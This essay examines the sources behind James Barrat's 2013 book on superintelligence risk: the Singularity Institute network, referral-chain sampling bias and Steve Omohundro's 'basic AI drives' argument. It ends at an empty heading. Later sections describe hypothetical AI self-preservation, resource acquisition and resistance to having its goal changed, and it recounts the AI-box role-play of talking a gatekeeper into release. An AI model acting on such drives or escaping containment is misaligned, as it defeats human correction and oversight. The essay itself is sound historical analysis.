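# The sources behind the first journalistic books on superintelligence risk

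## The books, the institutions and the state of AI in 2013

Thomas Dunne Books published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, by the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat, on October 1, 2013. Barrat argues that artificial intelligence could drive humanity to extinction, and probably will unless people begin preparing very carefully. His book is the fullest of a small group of works, most of them newspaper and magazine articles, in which journalists introduced general readers to this idea between 2013 and 2015. The journalists took the idea from researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs who had argued about it among themselves for more than a decade. Many of these people worked for, advised or spoke at the same few organisations.

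### Barrat and his book

Barrat was a documentary filmmaker, not a technology reporter. He told Science Book a Day (2013) that he had written and produced documentaries for about twenty years. The credits published with Danaylov's (2013) interview, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, list National Geographic films on the Gospel of Judas (2006) and the tomb of King Herod (2008), a film on cave diving in the Bahamas (2009) and the pilot of a History Channel series, *Digging for the Truth*. A reviewer for Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, described him as a filmmaker who focused on ancient history and inventions. He came to AI through a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke in 2000.

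The book keeps some of the form of a documentary. In an October 2013 review for Scientific American, titled *Our Final Invention*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes it as a chronicle of Barrat's travels to interview AI researchers and analysts, interspersed with Barrat's commentary. A writer who works this way depends heavily on the people he meets, especially when he comes to a technical field from outside.

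Clues in the text suggest that Barrat did much of his reporting between about 2009 and 2012. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt published on io9, he drives to Virginia to ask about the statistician I. J. Good, who "had died recently"; Good died in 2009. Barrat also interviews Michael Vassar as a serving president, a post Vassar held from 2009 to 2012, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first chapter gives the world population as 6.9 billion, which was correct for about 2010. Barrat therefore probably did most of his interviews before the results of late 2012 that turned the wider AI field toward deep learning.

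### The Singularity Institute and its Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Vassar led, is the organisation that matters most to the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then about twenty, founded it in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity", a term Kurzweil did much to popularise, referred to the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring that point closer, but he came to believe that a machine cleverer than its makers could destroy them. By the time the institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, its main concern was preventing this. He called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence designed from the start to act for human good.

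From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped to start it. The institute reported that the Summit drew about 1,000 people and that *TIME*, NPR, *Wired* and *The New York Times* had covered it. This description appears in a notice that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, sent to its staff before a visit from the institute. Not all the speakers believed in the Singularity. Brooks spoke in 2007, as did Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the science journalist John Horgan spoke in 2008. Barrat notes that the organisers invited people who thought the Singularity would never happen, and others who took the institute for an apocalyptic cult.

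In December 2012 the institute sold the conference to Singularity University (2012), a California organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. The buyer also acquired the name "Singularity Institute" and its web domain. The executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, explained the change to supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years, and that from 2013 it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

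On January 30, 2013, the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI (2013) gave the risk of confusion with Singularity University as the immediate reason. In its market research, researchers had also said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". Some supporters had their own reasons to welcome the change. One commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that "Singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning and gave newcomers odd first associations.

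Barrat's book came out eight months later and used the new name for nearly the whole history. In a passage that the newspaper Greater Kashmir reprinted as *Looking into the Future*, he introduces Vassar as the president of MIRI and says Vassar learned about MIRI in 2003, a decade before anyone used the name. He also writes that MIRI organises the Summit once a year, which was no longer true when the book was published. He mentions only once that MIRI was "then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence".

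The slip is small, but it misleads readers about whom Barrat interviewed, because the new name suggests a technical laboratory. His interviewees belonged to an organisation that, by its own account, was still putting most of its effort into winning supporters, so it had good reason to welcome a filmmaker who was writing a book. Barrat did, however, find Yudkowsky reclusive and stingy with his time. "Singularity Institute" is the accurate name for anything before 2013.

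### Oxford and the AGI conferences

The Singularity Institute's academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute, a small centre in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Its staff studied what Bostrom called existential risks, events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These included AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and molecular nanotechnology. The two institutes worked together. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong from Oxford and Kaj Sotala from the Singularity Institute published a joint paper on how people predict the arrival of AI.

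Both institutes worried about machines that hardly anyone was openly trying to build. The exception was the AGI community, a small group of researchers who said they were aiming for general intelligence. Baum described it in 2013 as a minor branch of the AI field with its own society, journal and conference series. Ben Goertzel, who ran the company Novamente, was its most energetic organiser. Its members disagreed about the dangers. Baum surveyed AGI researchers in 2009 and found them divided over what would happen and when.

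The people trying to build general AI and the people warning against it met at the same events. The 2012 AGI conference in Oxford had a special track on the impacts of AGI, according to the *December 2012 Newsletter*, which Maloney (2012) reposted in full to several mailing lists. The Singularity Institute had offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, won the prize for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". The same newsletter lists Hibbard among the institute's four new research associates.

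### What the words meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess or searching the web. Usage varied a little. Baum defined AGI by its breadth and expected it to think quite differently from a person, while Barrat mostly used the term for the point at which a machine matches human beings.

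Superintelligence, which Barrat calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a machine intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Barrat describes AGI as a bridge to ASI, relying on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can design better machines starts a runaway rise in intelligence.

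All the AI that readers could use in 2013 was narrow. In Barrat's examples, it recommended books, ran features of their smartphones and made most of the trades on Wall Street. IBM's Watson had beaten the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* two years before. The important change was researchers' use of deep learning, which has been behind most AI progress since 2012. Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made up of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. In training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly to shrink the error, repeating this over a very large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished network recognises a face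 or a spoken word.

Barrat thought neural networks would play a big part in AGI, but he described them as a tool already used in handwriting recognition, credit approval and financial modelling. For their future, he looked to the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg and two young companies, Numenta and Vicarious. Barrat listed Google and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the organisations pursuing human-level AI, alongside Cycorp, Numenta, Vicarious, Novamente and Self-Aware Systems. Novamente, which was Goertzel's company, and Self-Aware Systems, which belonged to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, were both tiny. Both men were among Barrat's main sources, and Omohundro supplied one of the book's central arguments.

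Most AI researchers avoided the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". There is little direct testimony about why, but several likely reasons are on record. Researchers had long promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them, and funders had made sharp cuts in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. They found that many of the dates clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts did no better than anyone else. A researcher who wanted a grant had good reason to talk about speech recognition or machine translation, where a test could show progress, rather than general intelligence.

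The words also had embarrassing associations. The journalist Miller (2013), in *Our Final Invention?*, introduced his interview with Barrat by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction "or the ravings of a crank". Many researchers also did not believe in what the second word described, and Baum wrote that most of them dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. An outsider looking for experts on superintelligence in 2010 would therefore have found very few in university computer science departments. The experts were mostly at the Singularity Institute, at Bostrom's institute or in the AGI community.

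### Journalists and advocates

Several other journalists went to the same places. Ross Andersen wrote about Bostrom's institute for *Aeon*, Richard Waters covered the subject for the *Financial Times*, Adrienne LaFrance wrote about robot ethics for *The Atlantic*, and Raffi Khatchadourian profiled Bostrom for *The New Yorker*. Miller turned his conversation with Barrat into a *Washington Post* column.

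Members of the circle also published books in these years, but those belong in a separate class because their authors had a professional stake in the case they were making or testing. Bostrom and Armstrong each wrote one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that an intelligence explosion would be sudden. Hanson was an inside critic on that point, since he held a research post at Bostrom's institute.

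| Date | Author | Title and outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Journalists** | | | |
| February 2013 | Ross Andersen | "Omens", *Aeon* | Bostrom's institute and the ways humanity might end |
| October 2013 | Barrat | *Our Final Invention*, Thomas Dunne Books | The case that superintelligence could cause extinction |
| December 2013 | Miller | "Artificial intelligence: Our final invention?", *The Washington Post* | A column based on an interview with Barrat |
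| October 2014 | Richard Waters | "Artificial intelligence: machine v man", *Financial Times* | Growing concern about superintelligence |
| January 2015 | Adrienne LaFrance | "Building Robots With Better Morals Than Humans", *The Atlantic* | How engineers might make machines behave ethically |
| November 2015 | Raffi Khatchadourian | "The Doomsday Invention", *The New Yorker* | A profile of Bostrom |
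| **Advocates and insiders** | | | |
| 2013 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, MIRI | How fast an intelligence explosion would run |
| 2014 | Stuart Armstrong | *Smarter Than Us*, MIRI | A short introduction to AI risk |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | *Superintelligence*, Oxford University Press | A philosopher's full treatment of the problem |

The two classes are less distinct than a table suggests. A writer's source network is the people they interview or quote, plus the jobs, conferences, funders and referrals that connect those people. Barrat's was unusually closely connected, and some of its ties were older than the institutes. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention on the history of the movement, reports that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both on a 1990s and 2000s email list for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Shane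 Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was on it too. The Summit brought many of the same people together in person. Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits, Yudkowsky at five and Goertzel at four, while Bostrom and Omohundro each appeared at one of the first two.

Some of the people who endorsed or wrote about *Our Final Invention* also had ties to this network. The endorsements on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book include one from Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and one from Vassar, its former president. Baum disclosed to his readers that he knew Barrat personally, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who wrote about the book for *The New Yorker*'s website, had spoken at the 2009 Summit.

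None of this makes the argument wrong. A new subject has few experts almost by definition, and the first people to take a danger seriously tend to find one another, so the subject may reach the public through a few dozen people who know one another. But if ten people have read each other's essays for years, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers, and a reader who meets them one at a time, chapter by chapter, can't easily tell the difference.

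## How Barrat found his sources and whom he interviewed

### From a film about HAL to the institute

In his 2000 interviews with Kurzweil, Brooks and Clarke, Barrat discussed HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew. Kurzweil and Brooks were untroubled. Barrat recalled for Science Book a Day that Kurzweil told him intelligent machines would not come like an alien invasion, "because they'll be made by us". Brooks insisted that robots with better AI would be allies. Clarke, whom Barrat visited in Sri Lanka, thought machines would eventually dominate mankind, since "intelligence will win out".

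In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat says that Clarke's view went against everything he had thought about AI, "so I began interviewing artificial intelligence experts". Danaylov goes further and credits the Clarke interview with transforming Barrat's opinion and making him write the book. But the book came out thirteen years after that interview, and clues in the text suggest that Barrat did most of his reporting in the last few of those years. Clarke seems to have given Barrat a worry without explaining it. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that Clarke "wasn't specific" about what would happen once people shared the planet with such machines.

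Clarke may still have contributed more to the book than its readers would guess. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, a 2017 interview on the geology blog Mountain Beltway, Barrat credited him with the idea that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, so smarter machines would take over the steering. Barrat was recalling a conversation from seventeen years earlier, and he said only that Clarke had said "something like this". He had made the same argument in his own voice in a 2013 interview with Science Book a Day, and he told Smithsonian magazine that understanding it had convinced him he was writing about the most important question of our time. If he remembered the conversation correctly, the simplest argument in the book came from a novelist, and Barrat heard it before he knew that the Singularity Institute existed.

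Barrat heard about the institute indirectly, when a friend told him about the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky took the part of a captive superintelligence and tried to talk a human "gatekeeper" into releasing it. The friend described a lone genius playing against millionaires, and much of the story was wrong. In the passage that Greater Kashmir reprinted, Barrat says he traced the story to one of the institute's websites, learned there that Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation, and began exchanging e-mails with him. Yudkowsky told him that the bets had been worth thousands of dollars at most and that he had talked his way out in three of five games. These corrections made Yudkowsky's own story less impressive, which evidently earned him some of Barrat's trust.

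Barrat then invited himself to the San Francisco apartment of Michael Vassar, his first interviewee at the institute. He says he was "pleased and amazed" that a nonprofit had taken up the dangers of AI and that clever young people were devoting their lives to the problem. He also hoped that Vassar would help him meet Yudkowsky.

A friend led Barrat to a website, which led him to Yudkowsky. This can fairly be called a referral chain, in which each source leads the writer to the next. As far as his account goes, approaching Vassar was Barrat's own idea, and any reporter might approach the president of an organisation whose founder is hard to reach. But his search then went from Yudkowsky to Vassar and back towards Yudkowsky, and each new conversation was with someone who already shared the same view.

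Vassar told Barrat that people who came to work at the institute were "the opposite of joiners" and usually saw AI's dangers before they knew the institute existed. If that were true, they would not simply have picked up their opinions from one another, and their agreement would be stronger evidence of those dangers. But Vassar's own history doesn't fit this claim well. Barrat reports that Vassar had been thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003, when he met Yudkowsky after reading his work online for years. According to Barrat, Vassar learned only then of the institute and of AI as the more urgent threat.

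### Why the institute was easy to report on

The Singularity Institute suited a writer from outside the field. It posted its papers publicly on its website, and its two-day Summit brought together programmers, neuroscientists, academics, entrepreneurs, ethicists and inventors. A newcomer could make more contacts there than in months of writing letters.

Its people were also willing to talk, and they spoke well. Yudkowsky answered Barrat's e-mails despite his reputation for reticence. Vassar welcomed Barrat, a stranger, into his home and gave him lines that a documentary maker could use at once. Barrat opens the chapter with one of them, a warning that general AI calls for much more caution than Ebola or plutonium. Vassar had degrees in biochemistry and business and had co-founded a company that licensed music to film and television producers, so he was used to explaining things to people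 outside his field.

Barrat did not expect the same openness from companies. He told Smithsonian magazine that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets, and that many AI makers who won DARPA contracts avoided subjects they considered political. In a statement that the physicist Stephen Hsu reposted on his blog in 2016, Barrat said AI had a catastrophic downside that "you'll never hear about from Google, Apple, IBM, and DARPA". Some of this is plausible, but it does not apply to universities, where computer scientists published their work and gave interviews. Few of them had a prepared opinion about superintelligence.

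Barrat also said that MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute were "almost alone" in addressing the problem, which was close to true in 2013. He could hardly have explained the case for alarm without them, but to judge that case he needed people with no stake in the answer.

### The people in the book

The table below lists the people connected with Barrat's reporting in his interviews and in the published extracts from the book. The list is incomplete because the extracts come from only three of the book's sixteen chapters (1, 3 and 7). The endnotes and index would supply the missing names. East Carolina University's library catalogue lists the notes on pages 269 to 310 of the 2015 paperback.

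| Name | Affiliation | Interviewed or quoted from print | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor; later at Google | Interviewed twice, the first time in 2000 | Low: people will merge with the machines |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist | Interviewed in 2000 | Low: robots will be allies |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Novelist | Interviewed in 2000 | High: machines will come to dominate |
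| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | E-mails; also quoted from print | High, unless designers build in friendliness from the start |
| Michael Vassar | Singularity Institute | Interviewed at home | High: worse than Ebola or plutonium |
| Steve Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | Probably interviewed; not confirmed | High by default, but careful design could make AI safe |
| Ben Goertzel | Novamente | Probably interviewed, going by Barrat's 2017 account | Said that AGI still needed a technical breakthrough; view of the danger not in the extracts |
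| Nick Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Quoted, apparently from print | Superintelligence differs in kind from other technologies |
| I. J. Good | Virginia Tech; died in 2009 | Quoted from his papers | Hopeful in 1965, expected extinction by 1998 |
| Golde Holtzman, Leslie Pendleton | Virginia Tech | Interviewed in person | Witnesses to Good's life and opinions |
| Vernor Vinge | Novelist and mathematician | Credited as a founder of the subject; interview not confirmed | High: superhuman machines would end the human era |
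| Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George, Stephen Grossberg | Numenta, Vicarious, Boston University | Chapter 7 describes their work without quoting an interview | Not in the extracts |
| Peter Norvig | Google | Not in the extracts; check the index | Not in the extracts |
| Computer security specialists | Unknown | Chapter 15 is the likely place; names not confirmed | Not in the extracts |

Barrat interviewed people from a wide range of occupations. Baum, in Scientific American, praised the "breadth" of the leading researchers and analysts he had interviewed, and Science News described the book as a chronicle of his discussions with scientists and engineers who were developing AI. But the interviewees who spoke about the danger itself, and thought it serious, came from a much smaller group. Apart from Clarke, Good and Vinge, everyone in the table with a high estimate of the danger worked for the Singularity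 Institute or had spoken at its Summit. None of the confirmed interviewees worked on deep learning.

Barrat probably did not interview Bostrom for the first chapter. He introduces a passage with the words "Oxford University ethicist Nick Bostrom puts it like this" and mentions no meeting. The passage appears to come from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which he warns against treating superintelligence as one more useful tool or imagining that it would think like a person. When Barrat has met someone, he usually describes the person or the setting. He describes Vassar's build and the view from his window, and he recounts how Pendleton took him to see Good's old house beside a noisy highway. The chapter includes no such details about Bostrom. Barrat may have spoken to him for a later chapter, and the book's index would help to settle that.

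Some of Barrat's material from Yudkowsky also comes from print. On the first page of chapter 2, Barrat quotes Yudkowsky's best-known sentence, that the AI does not hate you or love you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Yudkowsky had already published that line in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Readers can look up published quotations like this one, but a name in Barrat's notes doesn't necessarily mean that he interviewed that person.

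Barrat's attributions make it harder to tell how many sources he had. In the first chapter he writes that "AI theorists propose" that people can work out a machine's fundamental drives in advance, and later that "scientists do believe" AI will have drives of its own. He is mainly referring to Omohundro's argument, but a reader who first sees it attributed to "scientists" will probably imagine many more of them than there were.

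Brooks, who had built robots for decades and disagreed with the thesis, is the clearest case of an outsider with authority. But Barrat had interviewed him for a film about a fictional computer, about ten years before most of the reporting for the book, and the extracts do not show whether he went back to ask Brooks about Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's arguments. He did interview Kurzweil a second time. Norvig, who had spoken at the Summit, would have been a natural person to ask. The most useful addition to the table from the index would be whether Barrat asked him and what he answered.

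### How many pages each group gets

The starting pages of the chapters in the hardcover show roughly how much space each chapter takes. The sixteen chapters, excluding the introduction, fill 262 pages, from page 7 to page 268. The table sorts the chapters by their extracts, or by their titles if there are no extracts.

| Chapters | Main matter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Barrat's escape scenario and the problem it poses | 28 | 11% |
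| 3–6 | The Singularity Institute and Omohundro | 64 | 24% |
| 7 | Good and the intelligence explosion | 19 | 7% |
| 9–10 | Kurzweil and the Singularity | 29 | 11% |
| 15 | Malicious software and computer security | 21 | 8% |
| 8, 11–14, 16 | Mixed: the builders of general AI, the speed of takeoff, defences | 101 | 39% |

Chapters 3 to 6 take up just under a quarter of the book and come early, while a newcomer is still learning the vocabulary. Chapters 1 to 7 fill 111 pages, or 42% of the book, and readers spend all of them with the opposite view to Kurzweil's optimism before reaching the chapters about him. The extracts from these seven chapters follow a single line of thought, from a machine that improves itself to one that people cannot control.

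These figures measure chapter length, and a chapter is rarely devoted to one person. Chapter 7, for example, contains long stretches on codebreaking at Bletchley Park that don't argue for any position. The mixed chapters are the largest block and could change the balance either way, since they may include long exchanges with builders who thought the institute was wrong. A more accurate method would be to use the index to add up the pages on which each person speaks. Until someone does that, a quarter is a reasonable estimate for the part of the book built around the institute and Omohundro, but it doesn't establish how much they influenced the rest.

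In the catalogue summary, the publisher promises profiles of "tech visionaries, industry watchdogs, and groundbreaking AI systems". If the publisher meant the institute by "watchdogs", the word is odd, because a watchdog usually has some access to the industry it watches. The institute had no power to inspect laboratories, and its arguments were about machines that did not exist yet.

### What a short referral chain does to a sample

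Sociologists know the problem of referral chains well because they often use them to survey people nobody keeps a list of, such as injecting drug users. They start with a few people they can find, called seeds, and ask each one to recruit acquaintances, who then recruit others. Douglas Heckathorn's *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (1997) set out a more controlled form of this method. Each participant gets only a few coupons to pass on, so that one popular person cannot fill the sample with friends, and the researchers record who recruited whom. In later versions, researchers also ask participants how many others in the group they know, and give less weight to well-connected people because they are more likely to receive a coupon.

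Heckathorn treated recruitment as a Markov chain, a process in which the odds of the next step depend only on its current state. In such a chain, the influence of the seeds fades with every round. If people sometimes recruit from outside their own group, the sample eventually reaches the same mix of groups regardless of who the seeds were.

This takes time, and real studies may stop too soon. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling: An Assessment of Current Methodology* (2010), Krista Gile and Mark Handcock tested the method on simulated networks and concluded that the usual number of rounds was probably too small to remove the bias from the choice of seeds. The surveys they criticised had formal rules, coupons and statistical corrections. A journalist following up introductions has none of these and may stop after three or four people.

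This example illustrates the size of the effect with invented numbers, which are not an estimate of Barrat's network. Suppose a field has some insiders, who belong to a small circle worried about superintelligence, and a writer ends every interview by asking whom to see next. Insiders name another insider 80% of the time. Outsiders, who hardly know the circle, name an insider 1% of the time.

If x is the chance that the current interviewee is an insider, the chance for the next one is 0.8x + 0.01(1 − x). Over a long series of interviews this chance stops changing, so x = 0.8x + 0.01(1 − x), which gives x = 0.01/0.21. About 5% of the interviewees would therefore be insiders.

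If the writer starts with an insider and stops after four interviews, the second interviewee has an 80% chance of being an insider. The chance for the third is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 64%, and for the fourth about 52%. Counting the first, the average over the four is 74%, roughly fifteen times the long-run share of insiders. More interviews lower this average only slowly, to 46% after ten and 27% after twenty.

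Starting with an outsider produces the opposite error. The same arithmetic gives an average of only about 1% insiders over the first four interviews. A reporter who began in an ordinary computer science department in 2010 could have talked to several eminent people, heard nothing about superintelligence, and concluded that no serious person worried about it. That reporter would have missed the story, having sampled the field no better than Barrat did.

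Barrat did not find all his sources through a chain of referrals. Kurzweil and Brooks had been his sources since 2000, and he found Good's friends in Virginia himself. Finding sources independently is the usual way to correct for a poorly chosen first source, but it helps only if the writer asks the new sources the disputed question. Holtzman and Pendleton could tell Barrat what Good had believed but were in no position to judge whether he was right.

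Comparing Barrat's interviews with a survey makes most sense where he speaks about what AI researchers in general believe, because a survey is meant to estimate how common something is. The comparison is less fair to much of the book, where he may only want to present an important argument. The people who know that argument best are the right ones to ask for that purpose, so Barrat arguably needed strong critics more than a balanced sample, and two or three would have been enough.

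### What Barrat said about the experts

Barrat made such claims several times. When Science Book a Day asked him how AI researchers had received the book, he answered that he had interviewed a lot of them and "they're behind it", because they knew the safety issues better than anyone. Baum, however, remarked that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. Both can be right only if the researchers Barrat interviewed were unlike most of their colleagues, which is likely given how he found them. Their support is evidence that some people in the field took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how many did.

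Barrat also ran a small poll. He told Mountain Beltway that several years earlier he had asked some AI makers when AGI would arrive, and that "the mean date was 2045". A small number answered 2100, and a smaller number never. Tim Urban almost certainly described the same poll in 2015 on his blog *Wait But Why*, where he wrote that Barrat conducted it at Goertzel's annual AGI conference. Urban reports that 42% of respondents answered 2030 or earlier, another 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100, 10% after 2100 and 2% never.

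People who travel to a conference on general AI are more likely than other computer scientists to think it is possible and fairly near, so the poll reflects the views of the AGI community, not the whole AI field. The mean is also doubtful because, according to Urban, participants chose between ranges of years. Anyone who calculates an average has to decide which year stands for "after 2100" and leave out the people who answered "never". The percentages are more informative. Two thirds of this unusually hopeful group expected AGI by 2050, while about one in eight thought it would take until after 2100 or would never happen.

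By 2017, four years after publication, Barrat no longer relied on the poll. He told Mountain Beltway that advances in neural networks had brought AGI closer, and that he now agreed with Kurzweil that it would arrive in about 2030. For further reading he still recommended MIRI, where his own inquiries had led him, along with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

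Barrat's view of his opponents was similarly limited. When Smithsonian magazine asked who was most likely to try to refute him, he named Kurzweil, along with the transhumanists and "singularitarians" who expect people to merge with their machines. Kurzweil agreed with Barrat that superintelligence was coming within decades and disputed only the outcome. A researcher who thought such machines were centuries away, or who found the idea of a single scale of intelligence confused, would have disputed the premises they shared.

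Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that some experts thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. He also attributed the lack of action to DARPA funding and to normalcy bias, the habit of assuming that disasters will not happen. Readers can examine the claim about distance as an argument, but funding and bias explain why people might miss the danger only if Barrat is already right about it.

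A reviewer who knew the subject noticed the gap. Writing on the Bayesian Investor Blog in February 2014, he described the book as Yudkowsky's ideas in slightly better order and with less rigour. He found Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why so many self-described AI experts disagreed, and complained that Barrat dismissed critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. He expected the book to change few minds among people who already had an opinion. Most of Barrat's readers had no prior opinion and no way of knowing which objections he had left out.

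## Steve Omohundro's argument about machine drives

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that almost any sufficiently capable machine would try to protect itself and gather resources, whatever goal its makers had given it. This argument needed a strong critic more than any other idea in *Our Final Invention*. Barrat relies on it to explain how a machine with a harmless purpose could become dangerous without malice on anyone's part.

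### The scientist and his connections

Omohundro had the academic record that Yudkowsky and Vassar lacked. In his website biography, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he lists degrees in physics and mathematics from Stanford, a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and a professorship in computer science at the University of Illinois. He designed StarLisp, a language for programming parallel computers, and wrote the 3D graphics for the mathematical software Mathematica. He also worked on early machine-learning systems, including one that read lips. By 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto.

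Omohundro was also close to the Singularity Institute. He spoke at its Summit in September 2007, and the institute interviewed him the following month, according to Self-Aware Systems (2009). He later sat on its board of advisers. In November 2008 he appeared on a panel with Norvig and Goertzel, who co-edited the conference volume that contained Omohundro's best-known paper.

These people borrowed from one another. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro repeats Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky had already mentioned to the same conference, and cites Kurzweil for a possible date. But the drives argument drew on work from outside the group, chiefly the economic theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

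Omohundro could also explain his argument without mathematics, which made him especially useful to a journalist. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces it to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood this and explained it to his friends. Many adults were less receptive. He recalls audience members standing up, "red in the face", to scream that economics doesn't describe intelligence, so a reporter could have found critics at his lectures.

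### From a goal to a set of drives

Omohundro set out the argument in two papers, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In March 2008 he gave a ten-minute version at a workshop in Memphis, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He begins the talk by defining an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether the system uses neural networks, logical rules or anything else.

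If such a system can change its own program, almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm takes some effort to find but helps for as long as the system runs. But an accidental change to the goal would also last, and the result would be terrible by the standard of the present goal. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to study themselves carefully and write down their goals explicitly before they change anything.

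He then turns to expected utility, the standard economic account of rational choice. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The system also has a probability for each outcome, given each action it could take. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where *s* stands for an outcome, P(s | a) for its probability if the system takes action *a*, and U(s) for its utility. The sum covers all the outcomes, and a rational system takes the action with the highest total.

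Omohundro knew that nobody has to build a machine this way, but he argued that a system that chooses differently will waste its resources. In the Summit talk he imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in circles forever, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Similarly, a bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

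Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals meet. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. A self-improving machine could look for its weaknesses in advance and repair them. Omohundro concludes that these repairs would push very different designs towards the same expected-utility model.

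This is the most ambitious step in the argument, and it is open to doubt. Omohundro allows that some repairs may use more resources than they save. Expected utility is also of very little use in predicting what a system will do until someone specifies the utility function. For example, a machine that always obeys its owner can be maximising utility if its utility function rewards obedience. To conclude that a machine will try to preserve itself, Omohundro must also assume that its goal concerns results in the world and that it can usually produce more of those results by continuing to run.

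If that assumption holds, the rest follows quite easily. The 2007 paper names four drives:

- **Efficiency.** The machine can achieve more with the same energy, matter, space and time if it wastes less of them.
- **Self-preservation.** A machine that no longer exists can't win games, prove theorems or earn money.
- **Resource acquisition.** More computing power, energy and material help with almost any goal. Most of these resources are in space, so Omohundro joked that someone could build a chess machine "and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship".
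- **Creativity.** New methods can raise the machine's utility, and Omohundro thought that music, love and poetry might arise this way.

In the 2008 paper he drops creativity from the list and pays more attention to goals. He argues that a system will protect its utility function from change, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present goal. The chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

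In the abstract he posted in November 2007, Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He gave exceptions. A machine might give up part of its utility function if storing it took too much memory, or add a desire for revenge to deter an enemy. A machine with the goal of turning itself off would have no reason to protect itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds another exception, a machine with the goal of using as few resources as possible. Omohundro considered such cases too odd to matter for most real systems.

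### A chess machine and its off switch

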